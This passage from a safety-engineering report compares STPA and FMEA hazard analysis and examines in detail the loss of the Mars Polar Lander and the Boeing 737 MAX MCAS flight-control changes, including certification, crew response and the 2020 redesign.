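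An engineer might fix this by making the controller treat a missing reading as zero. If the alarm then sounded on a moving train, the doors would open while the train was still coasting. The analyst can catch this mistake by checking the changed design against the four kinds of unsafe control action again. A separate battery for the sensor would be a better fix, as long as someone checks what the controller will do when that battery is flat.

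A careful engineer using FMEA could also have found the original problem by asking what happens when the speed sensor loses power, so the example doesn't show that analysts find more hazards with STPA.

### Comparisons on the same system

As Sulaman and colleagues point out, people involved in developing STPA carried out the early comparisons of it with methods such as FMEA. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied STPA to TCAS II, which warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The research organisation MITRE had already made a fault tree of the same equipment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and Leveson judged the STPA analysis to be more complete. In a later comparison, which Sulaman and colleagues summarise, analysts used STPA on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude where radar separation rules would otherwise prevent it. They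 found 19 safety requirements missing from two official analysis documents.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested the methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of them master's students. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software controllers for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance, using a different method for each, so that each method was used once on every system. The students had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours for the task. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote and sorted them into types, such as a missing input or a wrong output.

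| Average for each method | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

If STPA and FMEA were equally effective, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about two times in a hundred (p = 0.021). STPA also took longer, and that difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

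The results for effectiveness rest on only nine group reports, three for each method, so one unusually good session could have changed them noticeably. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's measure of effectiveness is a bigger problem. The shares in the table's top row add up to 100%, as they would if the total counted a requirement again each time another group reported it. In that case the row shows only the relative length of each list. Nobody checked the lists against an independent record of what could go wrong, so a group could have scored well by writing down many unimportant requirements. The STPA groups used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes available, and some may have had more to add.

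Sulaman and colleagues got a less favourable result for STPA when they compared it with FMEA on the automatic braking system. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Another, who had experience of analysing safety-critical systems, then used FMEA on the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The STPA analyst had listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst listed 21. Thirteen of the FMEA entries matched 11 of the STPA ones, because some STPA hazards corresponded to two FMEA entries. This left 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found and 8 that only the FMEA analyst found. (Their diagram shows 9 for STPA, apparently because it subtracts the 13 matching FMEA entries from 22.)

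Two of the hazards that only the STPA analyst found came from interactions between components, and none of those that only the FMEA analyst found did. The STPA analyst also described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing messages. But the STPA analyst did not list the failure to switch to manual braking, which had one of the highest FMEA risk scores, or the attacker posing as a measuring device. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods give similar results.

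The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA analyst found half of the 22 hazards on the STPA list. If that analyst also found half of all the hazards in the system, the 19 distinct hazards on the FMEA list imply a total of 38. The two lists together contain 30, so both analysts would have missed eight. Some hazards are easier to spot than others, so the true total is probably higher than 38.

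### Whether analysts agree

Sulaman and colleagues had one analyst for each method, so differences between the lists could come from the analysts rather than the methods. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA and two other methods that treat accidents as problems of the whole system. They measured how consistent analysts' results were when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched a reference analysis. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but consistency and agreement with the reference were only weak to moderate for all three methods. If one person produces a different list on a second attempt, a single list from each of two people is poor evidence about which method is better.

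Investigators can also use STAMP after an accident, through a method called CAST. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet, two other methods for tracing the many causes of an accident. It found no meaningful difference among the three in how consistently analysts repeated their own work. This is little evidence of whether two different analysts would reach the same conclusions.

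Companies may be able to reduce the problem by combining several people's analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied Net-HARMS, another method that covers the whole system. Individual participants did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better. If, for example, each analyst finds 40% of the hazards and they all miss hazards independently, three analysts together find 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 78%, and five find about 92%. Adding analysts helps much less if they learned from the same examples, because they may well miss the same things, just as the two door protections that share a speed sensor can fail together.

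### Objections to STAMP and STPA

STPA produces a list of dangerous scenarios without probabilities, so a railway with forty scenarios and enough money to address five gets little help in choosing between them. Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA, unlike STPA, includes a step for ranking hazards. Leveson replies that the usual probability estimates are misleading. Analysts can estimate how often a valve will stick, but not how likely it is that a designer has wired its indicator light wrongly, so they leave the wiring out of the total. If they know about the wiring error, they should correct it instead of estimating its probability.

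This reply is convincing when the correction is cheap and creates no new danger. On the invented train, engineers have to decide how easily the doors should open in a tunnel, which depends on how often there are real fires and false alarms. They could use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probabilities for those they have data on. They would still have to check whether the events in each scenario are independent.

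The evidence on how much effort STPA takes is mixed. In the Stuttgart experiment, it took 23% longer than FMEA and 32% longer than fault trees. The two analysts in the automatic braking study spent about the same time, though they only estimated this afterwards. Leveson reports that in her experience the STAMP approach is less expensive than existing techniques. One possible reason is that an FMEA analyst starts with every way each component could fail, including many that do no harm, while an STPA analyst starts from the hazards and can stop looking for further causes once there is an effective protection. This advantage would grow with the number of components, so a two-hour exercise with novices may not reveal it.

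The method depends on the analyst's skill and on how completely the analyst has drawn the control structure. An analyst who left the power supply out of the drawing of the train would not find the outdated speed reading, just as nobody could predict the dishwasher's effect from the table for Foley's kitchen tap. FMEA has a similar weakness because its users start from a list of components. People who maintain or operate the system can help by checking the drawing for missing connections.

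STAMP's vocabulary also fits any accident after the fact. Some constraint would have prevented any unacceptable loss, and an investigator who knows the outcome can always name that constraint and report that nobody enforced it. Leveson warns in *Engineering a Safer World* that a critic who knows how things ended will overestimate how easily the people involved could have foreseen it. Her analyses of past accidents therefore can't show that an investigator using STAMP would have identified the missing constraints beforehand.

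A defender of STAMP can answer that an accident model is a guide to which questions to ask, and that chain-of-events models also fit every accident. On that view, STAMP's value depends on whether its users find more real hazards in advance or recommend better changes afterwards. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested CAST and similar methods in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and concluded that researchers still need to demonstrate that the methods work as expected.

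A more direct test of STPA would use a system that has been running for years. Researchers could give several teams its original design documents, hide its incident records, and count how many incidents each team predicted. They would also have to decide how to treat predicted hazards that do not appear in the records. Dallat and Salmon met a similar problem when participants listed risks missing from the reference list. Experts who looked at these apparent false alarms thought some might be real.

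## The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander, one of Leveson's examples of an accident in which no component failed, was a NASA spacecraft due to land near the south pole of Mars on 3 December 1999. Lockheed Martin built it, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project. Shortly before entering the atmosphere, the spacecraft turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. A review board spent the next three months looking for the cause. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists 33 ways the mission could have failed on arrival. The board rated seven of them plausible and judged it most probable that the software switched off the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

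### From the legs to the ground

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over. The lander could come down at an angle, so the designers let the first leg to touch the ground trigger the shutdown.

The software read every sensor 100 times a second. It ignored a single "on" reading, but after two in a row it set a stored marker for that leg to "landed". At a height of 40 metres, the software was allowed to use these markers to stop the engines. It first checked the sensors, and if one was on for two readings at that moment, it classed that sensor as broken and ignored that leg. It then stopped the engines if any other leg was marked "landed".

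The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could switch a sensor on for an instant. The board reconstructed the rest as follows:

| Time after entry | Event | Sensor | Stored marker | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 13 s | The legs unfold | On for a few hundredths of a second | Changes to "landed" | Not yet firing |
| The next minute | The lander drops its parachute | Off | Still "landed" | Firing |
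| 5 min 16 s | The lander reaches 40 metres | Off, so it passes the check | Still "landed" | Stop |

At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars accelerates a falling object by about 3.7 metres per second every second. The lander would therefore have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second.

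The sources disagree about the height at which the legs unfolded. The JPL board put it at about 1,500 metres. The landing timeline in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), by a separate review team, gives 4.8 kilometres. The higher figure is easier to believe because the same timeline puts the lander still at 2.4 kilometres 28 seconds later. In both accounts the false signal came more than a minute before the software acted on it.

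A false signal changed the marker only if it covered two consecutive readings, which were 10 milliseconds apart. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always did, and one shorter than 10 never did. Between those lengths it depended on timing, and a 16-millisecond signal had about six chances in ten. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. In each test, one leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines whatever the timing. The board thought it almost certain that at least one leg had done the same above Mars.

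### A fix for the computer's workload

The software read the sensors earlier than it needed to because of a requirement in a change notice of September 1996. Sudden jumps in the computer's workload had caused trouble on other spacecraft, so the project's engineers decided that the software should start reading the touchdown sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere and continue at a constant rate. This local fix protected the computer against a known problem, but it also gave the landing software readings from the one moment when the sensors were likely to be wrong. If the readings had begun at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

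The change notice contained a safeguard. The same requirement ruled out any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that the engineers later raised to 40. They intended this limit to cover broken sensors and false signals, but they did not write that down. Other engineers then turned the system requirements into requirements for the software:

| | System requirements | Software requirements |
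|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 100 times a second, from before entry | 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Height limit | No use of the data until 40 metres | Missing |
| Broken sensors | Test each sensor before using its data | Mark a sensor as bad if it is on for two readings when the shutdown is enabled |
| Touchdown | Two readings in a row from one sensor | Two readings in a row from any good sensor |
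| False signal from the legs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Information about the known false signal was therefore lost in two stages. The system requirements stated the rule but not the reason for it, and the software requirements omitted both.

Reading the sensors early was dangerous only because the software also kept the old marker. The team working on the 2001 lander fixed the fault by adding one line of code that reset the marker to "not landed" before each comparison of two readings. With that line, the software could safely read the sensors all the way down.

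### Tests that came close

Engineers had several chances to find the fault. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and nobody else at the review knew about the signals. The people who had tested the legs may not have known how the software used the sensors, in which case they had little reason to warn anyone.

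On 4 June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs of the complete spacecraft with the landing software running. This test could have exposed the fault, but the software received nothing from the sensors because they had been connected wrongly, owing to an error in a wiring drawing. The technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing and the software did not register it. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet again, this time successfully, but did not unfold the legs again. The second push showed that the sensors could detect a real touchdown, but it could not reveal the false signal, which appeared only when the legs moved into place.

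Engineers also tested the software with a sensor that was permanently on. The software classified the sensor as broken, ignored it and shut the engines down correctly when the other legs touched the ground, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. But a permanently-on sensor was less dangerous than a working one that had been on for 25 milliseconds, because by 40 metres the working sensor looked healthy and the software still used its old marker.

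In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, which the same project had built. JPL then gathered more than 50 senior specialists to draw up a fault tree for the upcoming landing. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but were satisfied after Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing. A conventional method of analysis therefore found the hazard in time, but the check on whether the protection against it worked was inadequate.

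Engineers discovered the fault by accident during a test run on the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway.

Investigators found another software fault that tests had missed in a similar way. If the lander received no commands from Earth for a set time, it was supposed to switch to its backup receiver. After landing, though, the countdown started only when the first command arrived, so it would never start if the main receiver was already broken. In the tests, engineers had always sent commands between the simulated landing and the simulated breakdown, so the countdown was already running. A separate sequence a few days into the mission would in most cases have switched receivers anyway.

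Money and time were short throughout the project. JPL had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which had reached Mars in 1997. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. The JPL board blamed these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups. That judgement is about the project as a whole, and is not evidence that a better-funded team would have repeated the leg test.

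### How certain the cause is

No flight data confirm any of this. To save money, the project had decided to pay only for what directly helped the lander reach the surface safely, so the lander sent no data to Earth during its descent. The board accepted this as a reasonable choice for one project but not for a programme that planned to send more landers.

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concluded that nobody can know whether the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, but that if it did, an early shutdown was almost certain. The leg tests support the conclusion that the engines would have shut down early, but don't show whether they ever fired. The lander might have lost control as fuel moved between its tanks, for instance, or come down on a steep slope. Casani (2000), who chaired the JPL board, called the evidence for early shutdown compelling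 in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* but added that other causes could not be ruled out.

The loss of two small probes, together called Deep Space 2, counts against the engine explanation. They travelled to Mars on the same carrier as the lander and were to strike the surface about 60 kilometres away from it. They were never heard from either, and the lander's engines could not have caused their loss. If the lander had failed to separate from the carrier, the probes could not have separated, and a single fault would explain all three losses. The board investigated this closely and thought it unlikely, because engineers had tested all the release circuits before launch. The probes also had their own weaknesses, since nobody had tested a complete probe in an impact with its power on. Two unrelated failures on the same day would be a coincidence, but a less surprising one because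 neither spacecraft had been fully tested.

### An interaction accident or a missing requirement

If the board was right about the engines, whether any component failed depends on which document sets the requirements. The software met its own specification, which called for two "on" readings in a row from a good sensor but did not say when they had to occur. It violated the system requirement because it used data from far above 40 metres to stop the engines. Leveson's description of the loss as an interaction accident fits if the software is judged by its own specification. The JPL board, considering what the system was meant to do, wrote that the software "was not properly implemented".

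There is a good case for the more ordinary description. The correction took one line of code, and the board thought that a routine test would have caught the fault if the software's requirements had included protection against the false signals. Blackburn, Busser and Nauman (2002), in *Interface-Driven Model-Based Test Automation*, reported finding the error in less than 24 hours, without knowing the cause of the loss. They turned the requirements for the touchdown software into a formal model, from which a program generated tests. Two of the three had invented that program. The team also started with this one module of the lander's software, and their description of it includes the known false signal, which the people who wrote and reviewed the original code had not heard about. Their result shows that the fault was easy to find once somebody had connected the module with the false signal.

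Copying the missing sentence into the software requirements might not have been enough. The code held back the shutdown until 40 metres, so a programmer who did not count storing a reading as using it could have believed that the code already obeyed the height limit. To find the fault, a tester would have had to try a signal that came and went during the descent. The obvious test, with a sensor stuck on, passed. A safer requirement would have stated that the legs produce false signals when they unfold and that the software must discard them. Writing it required knowing both what the leg tests had shown and that the software remembered old readings, and no one on the project seems to have known both.

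The loss was therefore an interaction accident that a better specification would probably have prevented, so it is only weak evidence that such accidents need an entirely new kind of analysis. STAMP, Leveson's control-based accident model, describes the last minute well, since the software was a controller with a wrong model of the lander's position. But simpler measures could also have prevented the loss, such as repeating the leg test with the correct wiring or including the sensor engineer in the code review.

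The missing interaction fits best of the four routes from a local fix to a system-level failure, because the requirement to read the sensors early did not account for how the legs affected them. The case also partly fits the uneven fix, since the full change notice went into the system requirements but its safeguard was left out of the software requirements. There may also have been a broken assumption. The board suggested that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have thought the height limit had already dealt with them, but it had no evidence that this happened. The new part fits poorly, because early reading only changed when an existing component started work.

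## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control changes

The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because of one fix and one missing requirement. The Boeing 737 MAX, which US regulators approved in 2017, became dangerous through a longer series of changes, several of which addressed problems left by earlier ones. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

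After the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA (2020) described the repairs to the aircraft and how it had checked them.

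### New engines and a lighter control column

The 737 was first approved in 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. The MAX has larger, more powerful engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward because of their size.

The engines' new position mattered when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high. If the angle is too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. US rules require the control column to resist a pilot who is pulling the aircraft towards a stall. On the MAX, the engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow in tight turns and close to a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel like the NG to pilots who moved between them.

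Boeing chose to restore the feel with software. It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to an existing system that already adjusted the tail automatically. Two surfaces on the tail control whether the nose points up or down. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the horizontal stabiliser. Pilots can also tilt the stabiliser itself with electric switches, which is called trimming, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder on the column. MCAS operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

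The regulators wrote their rules before anyone had used the stabiliser to change the feel of the column in this way. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate study of it, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version, but the panel found important differences between the two.

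### From fast turns to slow flight

Boeing originally needed MCAS for high-speed turns. During flight tests, engineers found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and they extended MCAS to correct that. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the software had to move the stabiliser further, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

Boeing made this extension in a revision of the software's requirements, after it had analysed the failures of the earlier version:

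| Requirements for MCAS | Speeds covered | Documented safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only | Yes |
| Revision D | Low speeds added | None found |
| Revision E, the approved version | High and low speeds | None found |

Boeing saw no need to revise the safety assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. This was partly reasonable, because a given movement of the stabiliser has more effect at high speed. But the extension allowed larger movements, and a stabiliser that tilts 2.5 degrees just after take-off stays there while the aircraft accelerates, unless somebody moves it back.

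Aviation engineers rate failures by their effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more serious failures must be less likely. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. The failure it rated hazardous could have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing met this limit by multiplying the probability of a system failure by 0.001, to represent the chance that the aircraft would be in certain parts of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. This allowed the system itself to be a thousand times less reliable. The panel noted that the method was not standard and that the factor was meant for choosing flight tests. The rarity of a manoeuvre also gives no protection against a sensor that wrongly reports one during an ordinary climb.

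The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with their electric trim switches, but releasing the switches reset it. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, moving the stabiliser by the same amount regardless of its current position.

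Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one because it assumed that the crew would fully retrim the aircraft after each. Suppose instead that MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the crew reverses only one degree. Each cycle then adds 1.5 degrees of error, so after three cycles the aircraft is 4.5 degrees out of trim, almost twice the largest single command.

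Boeing's engineers also missed the problem in a separate analysis of combined failures, because they examined only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. They had already rated this case catastrophic, so they did not revise the analysis when they added MCAS. But a single false reading is much more likely than two simultaneous faults, and MCAS had made one far more dangerous.

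### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false MCAS activation. FAA guidance for flight tests often allows one second to notice a malfunction and three more to respond, and Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond within those four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. Without pilot intervention, MCAS would take just over nine seconds to complete a 2.5-degree command.

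The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second pilot response time. Three of those seconds go back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots measured much longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. The FAA wrote the guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and how to respond.

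In its calculation, Boeing considered the moving stabiliser separately from the other cockpit effects of a false sensor reading. The reading could also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and make the speed and altitude displays disagree. Crews on older 737s could get these warnings too, but their aircraft did not push the nose down at the same time. Boeing carried over its assumptions about how crews would respond and did not fully assess their workload with MCAS added.

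Pilots lacked two things that might have helped them understand the problem. The first was a description of MCAS in the operating manual. Boeing removed it from the draft in early 2016, around the time of the low-speed extension, without a formal process for getting every discipline's agreement. As a result, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed did not fully know what MCAS did. The second was an "AOA DISAGREE" message, meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. Boeing intended it for every MAX, but the display software showed it only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The message would have pointed to the faulty sensor, though it could not have stopped MCAS.

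### Lion Air 610 and the cutout switches

Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repairer had miscalibrated. The sensor's false readings activated MCAS repeatedly, and the crew lost control.

The flight recorder showed that the same aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight. That crew followed the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, used two cutout switches to shut off the motor that tilts it, and continued to their destination. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew with no warning could identify the problem and deal with it. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive requiring crews to use a revised version of the procedure as an interim measure while Boeing changed the software.

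One successful flight was weak evidence for that conclusion. Two crews had faced the fault, and one had lost the aircraft. The earlier flight showed that the procedure could work, but not how often an average crew would complete it in time.

The cutout switches stopped MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser motor, which also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. A crew therefore needed to correct the trim electrically before using the switches. If they used the switches too soon, they were left with a stabiliser in the wrong position and a wheel that might be very hard to turn.

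Pilots had little chance to learn how speed affects the force on the wheel. Their simulator course covered a runaway stabiliser but did not specifically cover this effect. Boeing's engineering simulator, which the panel tried, did not reproduce the force at all.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, and killed 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the pilots agreed to use the cutout switches and then found that they could not trim by hand. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim inputs from the pilots near the end of the flight, followed about five seconds later by another automatic nose-down movement.

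The remedy therefore stopped MCAS for a while but did not get the aircraft back into trim. This weakness follows from how the switches work, although one flight is not enough to determine how much of the difficulty came from the force needed to turn the trim wheel and how much from the crew's speed, workload and training. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two accidents.

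The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the procedure stress electric trimming and allow for crews who use the switches too early. The FAA later approved a revised checklist, which requires pilots to memorise steps for controlling the nose with the column and the speed with the engines. It also includes a note that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn.

### The changed-product rule

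In the United States, a new aircraft design must meet the latest safety standards. Under the changed-product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design must show that the changed parts, and the areas they affect, meet the applicable standards, but it may leave the rest unchanged. The standards for the MAX therefore dated from various years between 1967 and the time of the project.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. It thought the rule dealt well with separate changes but not with their cumulative effects, the way systems work together, or the demands on pilots. The angle-of-attack sensors are the clearest example. Boeing had not changed them since the NG, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule gave nobody a reason to re-examine them, even though they affected MCAS. Some members of the panel recommended that applicants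 examine the change, the areas it affects, and the areas that affect it.

During the project, FAA staff raised the concern that the differences between the NG and the MAX might together call for more pilot training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that its earlier projects had set no precedent for assessing cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots, although the first officer of Ethiopian 302 had come straight to the MAX. Boeing used the risk of confusing NG pilots as a reason to keep some older standards for cockpit alerts.

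The documents made MCAS hard to assess as a whole, because many were revisions of papers written for the NG and the description of MCAS was spread among several of them. Boeing did not update the certification plans to mention the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to a unit inside Boeing, including the review of MCAS-related safety documents that the FAA had at first kept for itself. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel reported signs that some Boeing staff who made decisions on the FAA's behalf had come under undue pressure. It believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS, which is plausible but impossible to check.

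Members of the panel proposed reversing the starting assumption, so that applicants would treat a change as affecting the whole aircraft until they show otherwise, with the depth of analysis proportional to the change's effect. This qualification is necessary because nobody can re-examine an entire airliner for every new bracket. But someone still has to estimate the effect before deciding how closely to look, and Boeing's mistake about the low-speed extension was in that kind of estimate.

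### The 2020 redesign

The FAA listed seven problems for Boeing to correct before the MAX could fly again:

| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | It compares both sensors |
| It could activate again and again on one false reading | It activates once, until the angle has fallen and risen again |
| Its commands could add up until the elevators could not counter them | A limit leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |
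| Crews could not cope with the stabiliser and the other warnings together | The three changes above, eight new or revised checklists and more training |
| The "AOA DISAGREE" message depended on an optional gauge | The message works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | Each flight control computer checks the other's commands |
| Repair of the Lion Air sensor had left it miscalibrated | The repair manual requires a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors before returning each aircraft to service |

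If the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. For smaller differences, it uses the middle of three values, which are the two current readings and the value it used last. For example, if the last value was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 9, it uses 4. This limits the effect of a faulty sensor whose readings swing back and forth.

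As with the monitors described earlier, turning MCAS off is safe only if the aircraft can fly safely without it. FAA pilots therefore tested stalls with MCAS on and off, and the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules in both cases. They also confirmed that a crew could continue the flight and land safely after losing the whole automatic trim function.

In the new design, MCAS still relies on a single sensor if the electronics detect that the other sensor's circuit has failed. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Even if one occurred, a false reading could produce only one command of up to 2.5 degrees.

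The protection against computer faults came from studying the system as a whole. Boeing wrote a single safety analysis of the automatic trim system and everything that sends signals to it or receives them from it. While reviewing this analysis, Boeing and the FAA found a very rare computer failure that would have required the pilots to act quickly. Boeing added the cross-check so that safety would not depend on a quick response from the pilots. The check then caused a warning light to come on during a test flight because the two computers had received slightly different inputs, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

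In the wider review, engineers also found that some of the wires that control the stabiliser ran too close together, so a short circuit might have created a hazard. A 2007 standard that applied to the MAX, but not to earlier 737s, forbade this. Boeing rerouted wires in 12 areas of the aircraft.

The FAA rejected one further protection because of its effects on the rest of the cockpit. A false sensor reading could still set off the stick shaker, and some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. Six FAA pilots tried this in simulators over 42 test cases. They could not reach the breaker with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat and search for it. Pulling one nearby breaker by mistake would also silence the shaker, but with other effects that the crew might not notice. Since the FAA rated the false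 shaking as major rather than hazardous, it decided that the procedure carried more risk than benefit.

More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review, which took over 22 months and 60,000 hours. The FAA also consulted independent technical experts and took part in a joint evaluation of pilot training with Brazil, Canada and the European Union. An FAA board had judged from an early version of the new software that pilots would need only ground training. After further changes and the joint evaluation, the FAA required simulator training as well.

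This review was much wider than the original approval, but it had limits. Only four airline crews took part in the main test of how ordinary pilots would respond, and each flew at least four of the seven failure scenarios. Boeing produced most of the data, and the FAA checked a selection and repeated some tests. The FAA also classed the redesign as neither a substantial nor a significant change under the changed-product rule, so the rule alone would not have required such a wide review. Its breadth came from decisions made after two accidents.

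### Whether a single sensor was a plain error

A simpler explanation of the accidents is that no competent designer should let one sensor push an airliner's nose down. An engineer using failure modes and effects analysis could ask what happens when the sensor reads too high, and would trace the effect to MCAS in one step. The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports this view well. MCAS could not compare sensors and had no overall limit on its commands, although published guidance described such protections. Boeing itself instructed designers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to protect against it in the design, before relying on pilots.

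Boeing's engineers had considered false activation but underestimated how serious it would be. The severity depended on how far the stabiliser moved at low speed, how often MCAS repeated its command, which other warnings sounded, and how quickly surprised pilots would react. None of these is a property of the sensor, so engineers analysing the sensor alone could find the failure, underestimate its consequences, and accept a design that relied on a single sensor. MCAS was a new part that could act at the wrong time, and it also broke an old assumption about how crews cope with a false reading.

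Under a strict design rule requiring two sensors for any function that can move a flight control, engineers would not have needed to judge the severity correctly first. The panel made a similar recommendation. It asked for all flight-critical functions to tolerate faults better, as far as practicable, because some assumptions will turn out to be wrong. Such a rule adds equipment and software to many functions that would never have caused harm, and these additions can have faults too. The rule would probably have prevented both accidents, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the rare computer fault, which had nothing to do with the sensors.

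### How investigators weighed the causes

The investigators disagreed mainly about which events to emphasise, partly because they had different tasks. According to the passages the FAA quotes, Indonesia's accident investigators traced the Lion Air sensor back through its repair and installation. They could not establish whether anyone had properly tested the sensor after installing it, but they confirmed that the existing installation test would have revealed the miscalibration.

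The FAA treated the crews' workload as one of several causes in both accidents and found that the repeated nose-down commands added more to that workload than anything else. It acknowledged that airline maintenance, operators' compliance with rules and the quality of pilot training might also have played a part, but left those subjects to other organisations. The international panel concentrated on certification, including the FAA's own work. It treated the crews' responses mainly as evidence that the assumptions about pilots were wrong. It had no maintenance specialists and reached no conclusion on whether mechanics were adequately trained.

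The design matters most for preventing another accident. A better repair check protects against a miscalibrated sensor but not against one that a bird has broken. Better training helps only the crews who receive it and remember it under pressure. Limiting MCAS to a single, bounded command reduces the danger in all these cases. This does not settle how much blame each organisation deserves, because the Lion Air aircraft might have survived if any one of several people had acted differently.

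### Certification since 2020

The US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 added requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors, meaning how pilots understand and use a system. The panel had found weaknesses in both areas of the MAX's approval. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) describes the MAX 10, the largest version, as the first commercial model approved under the act's full requirements.

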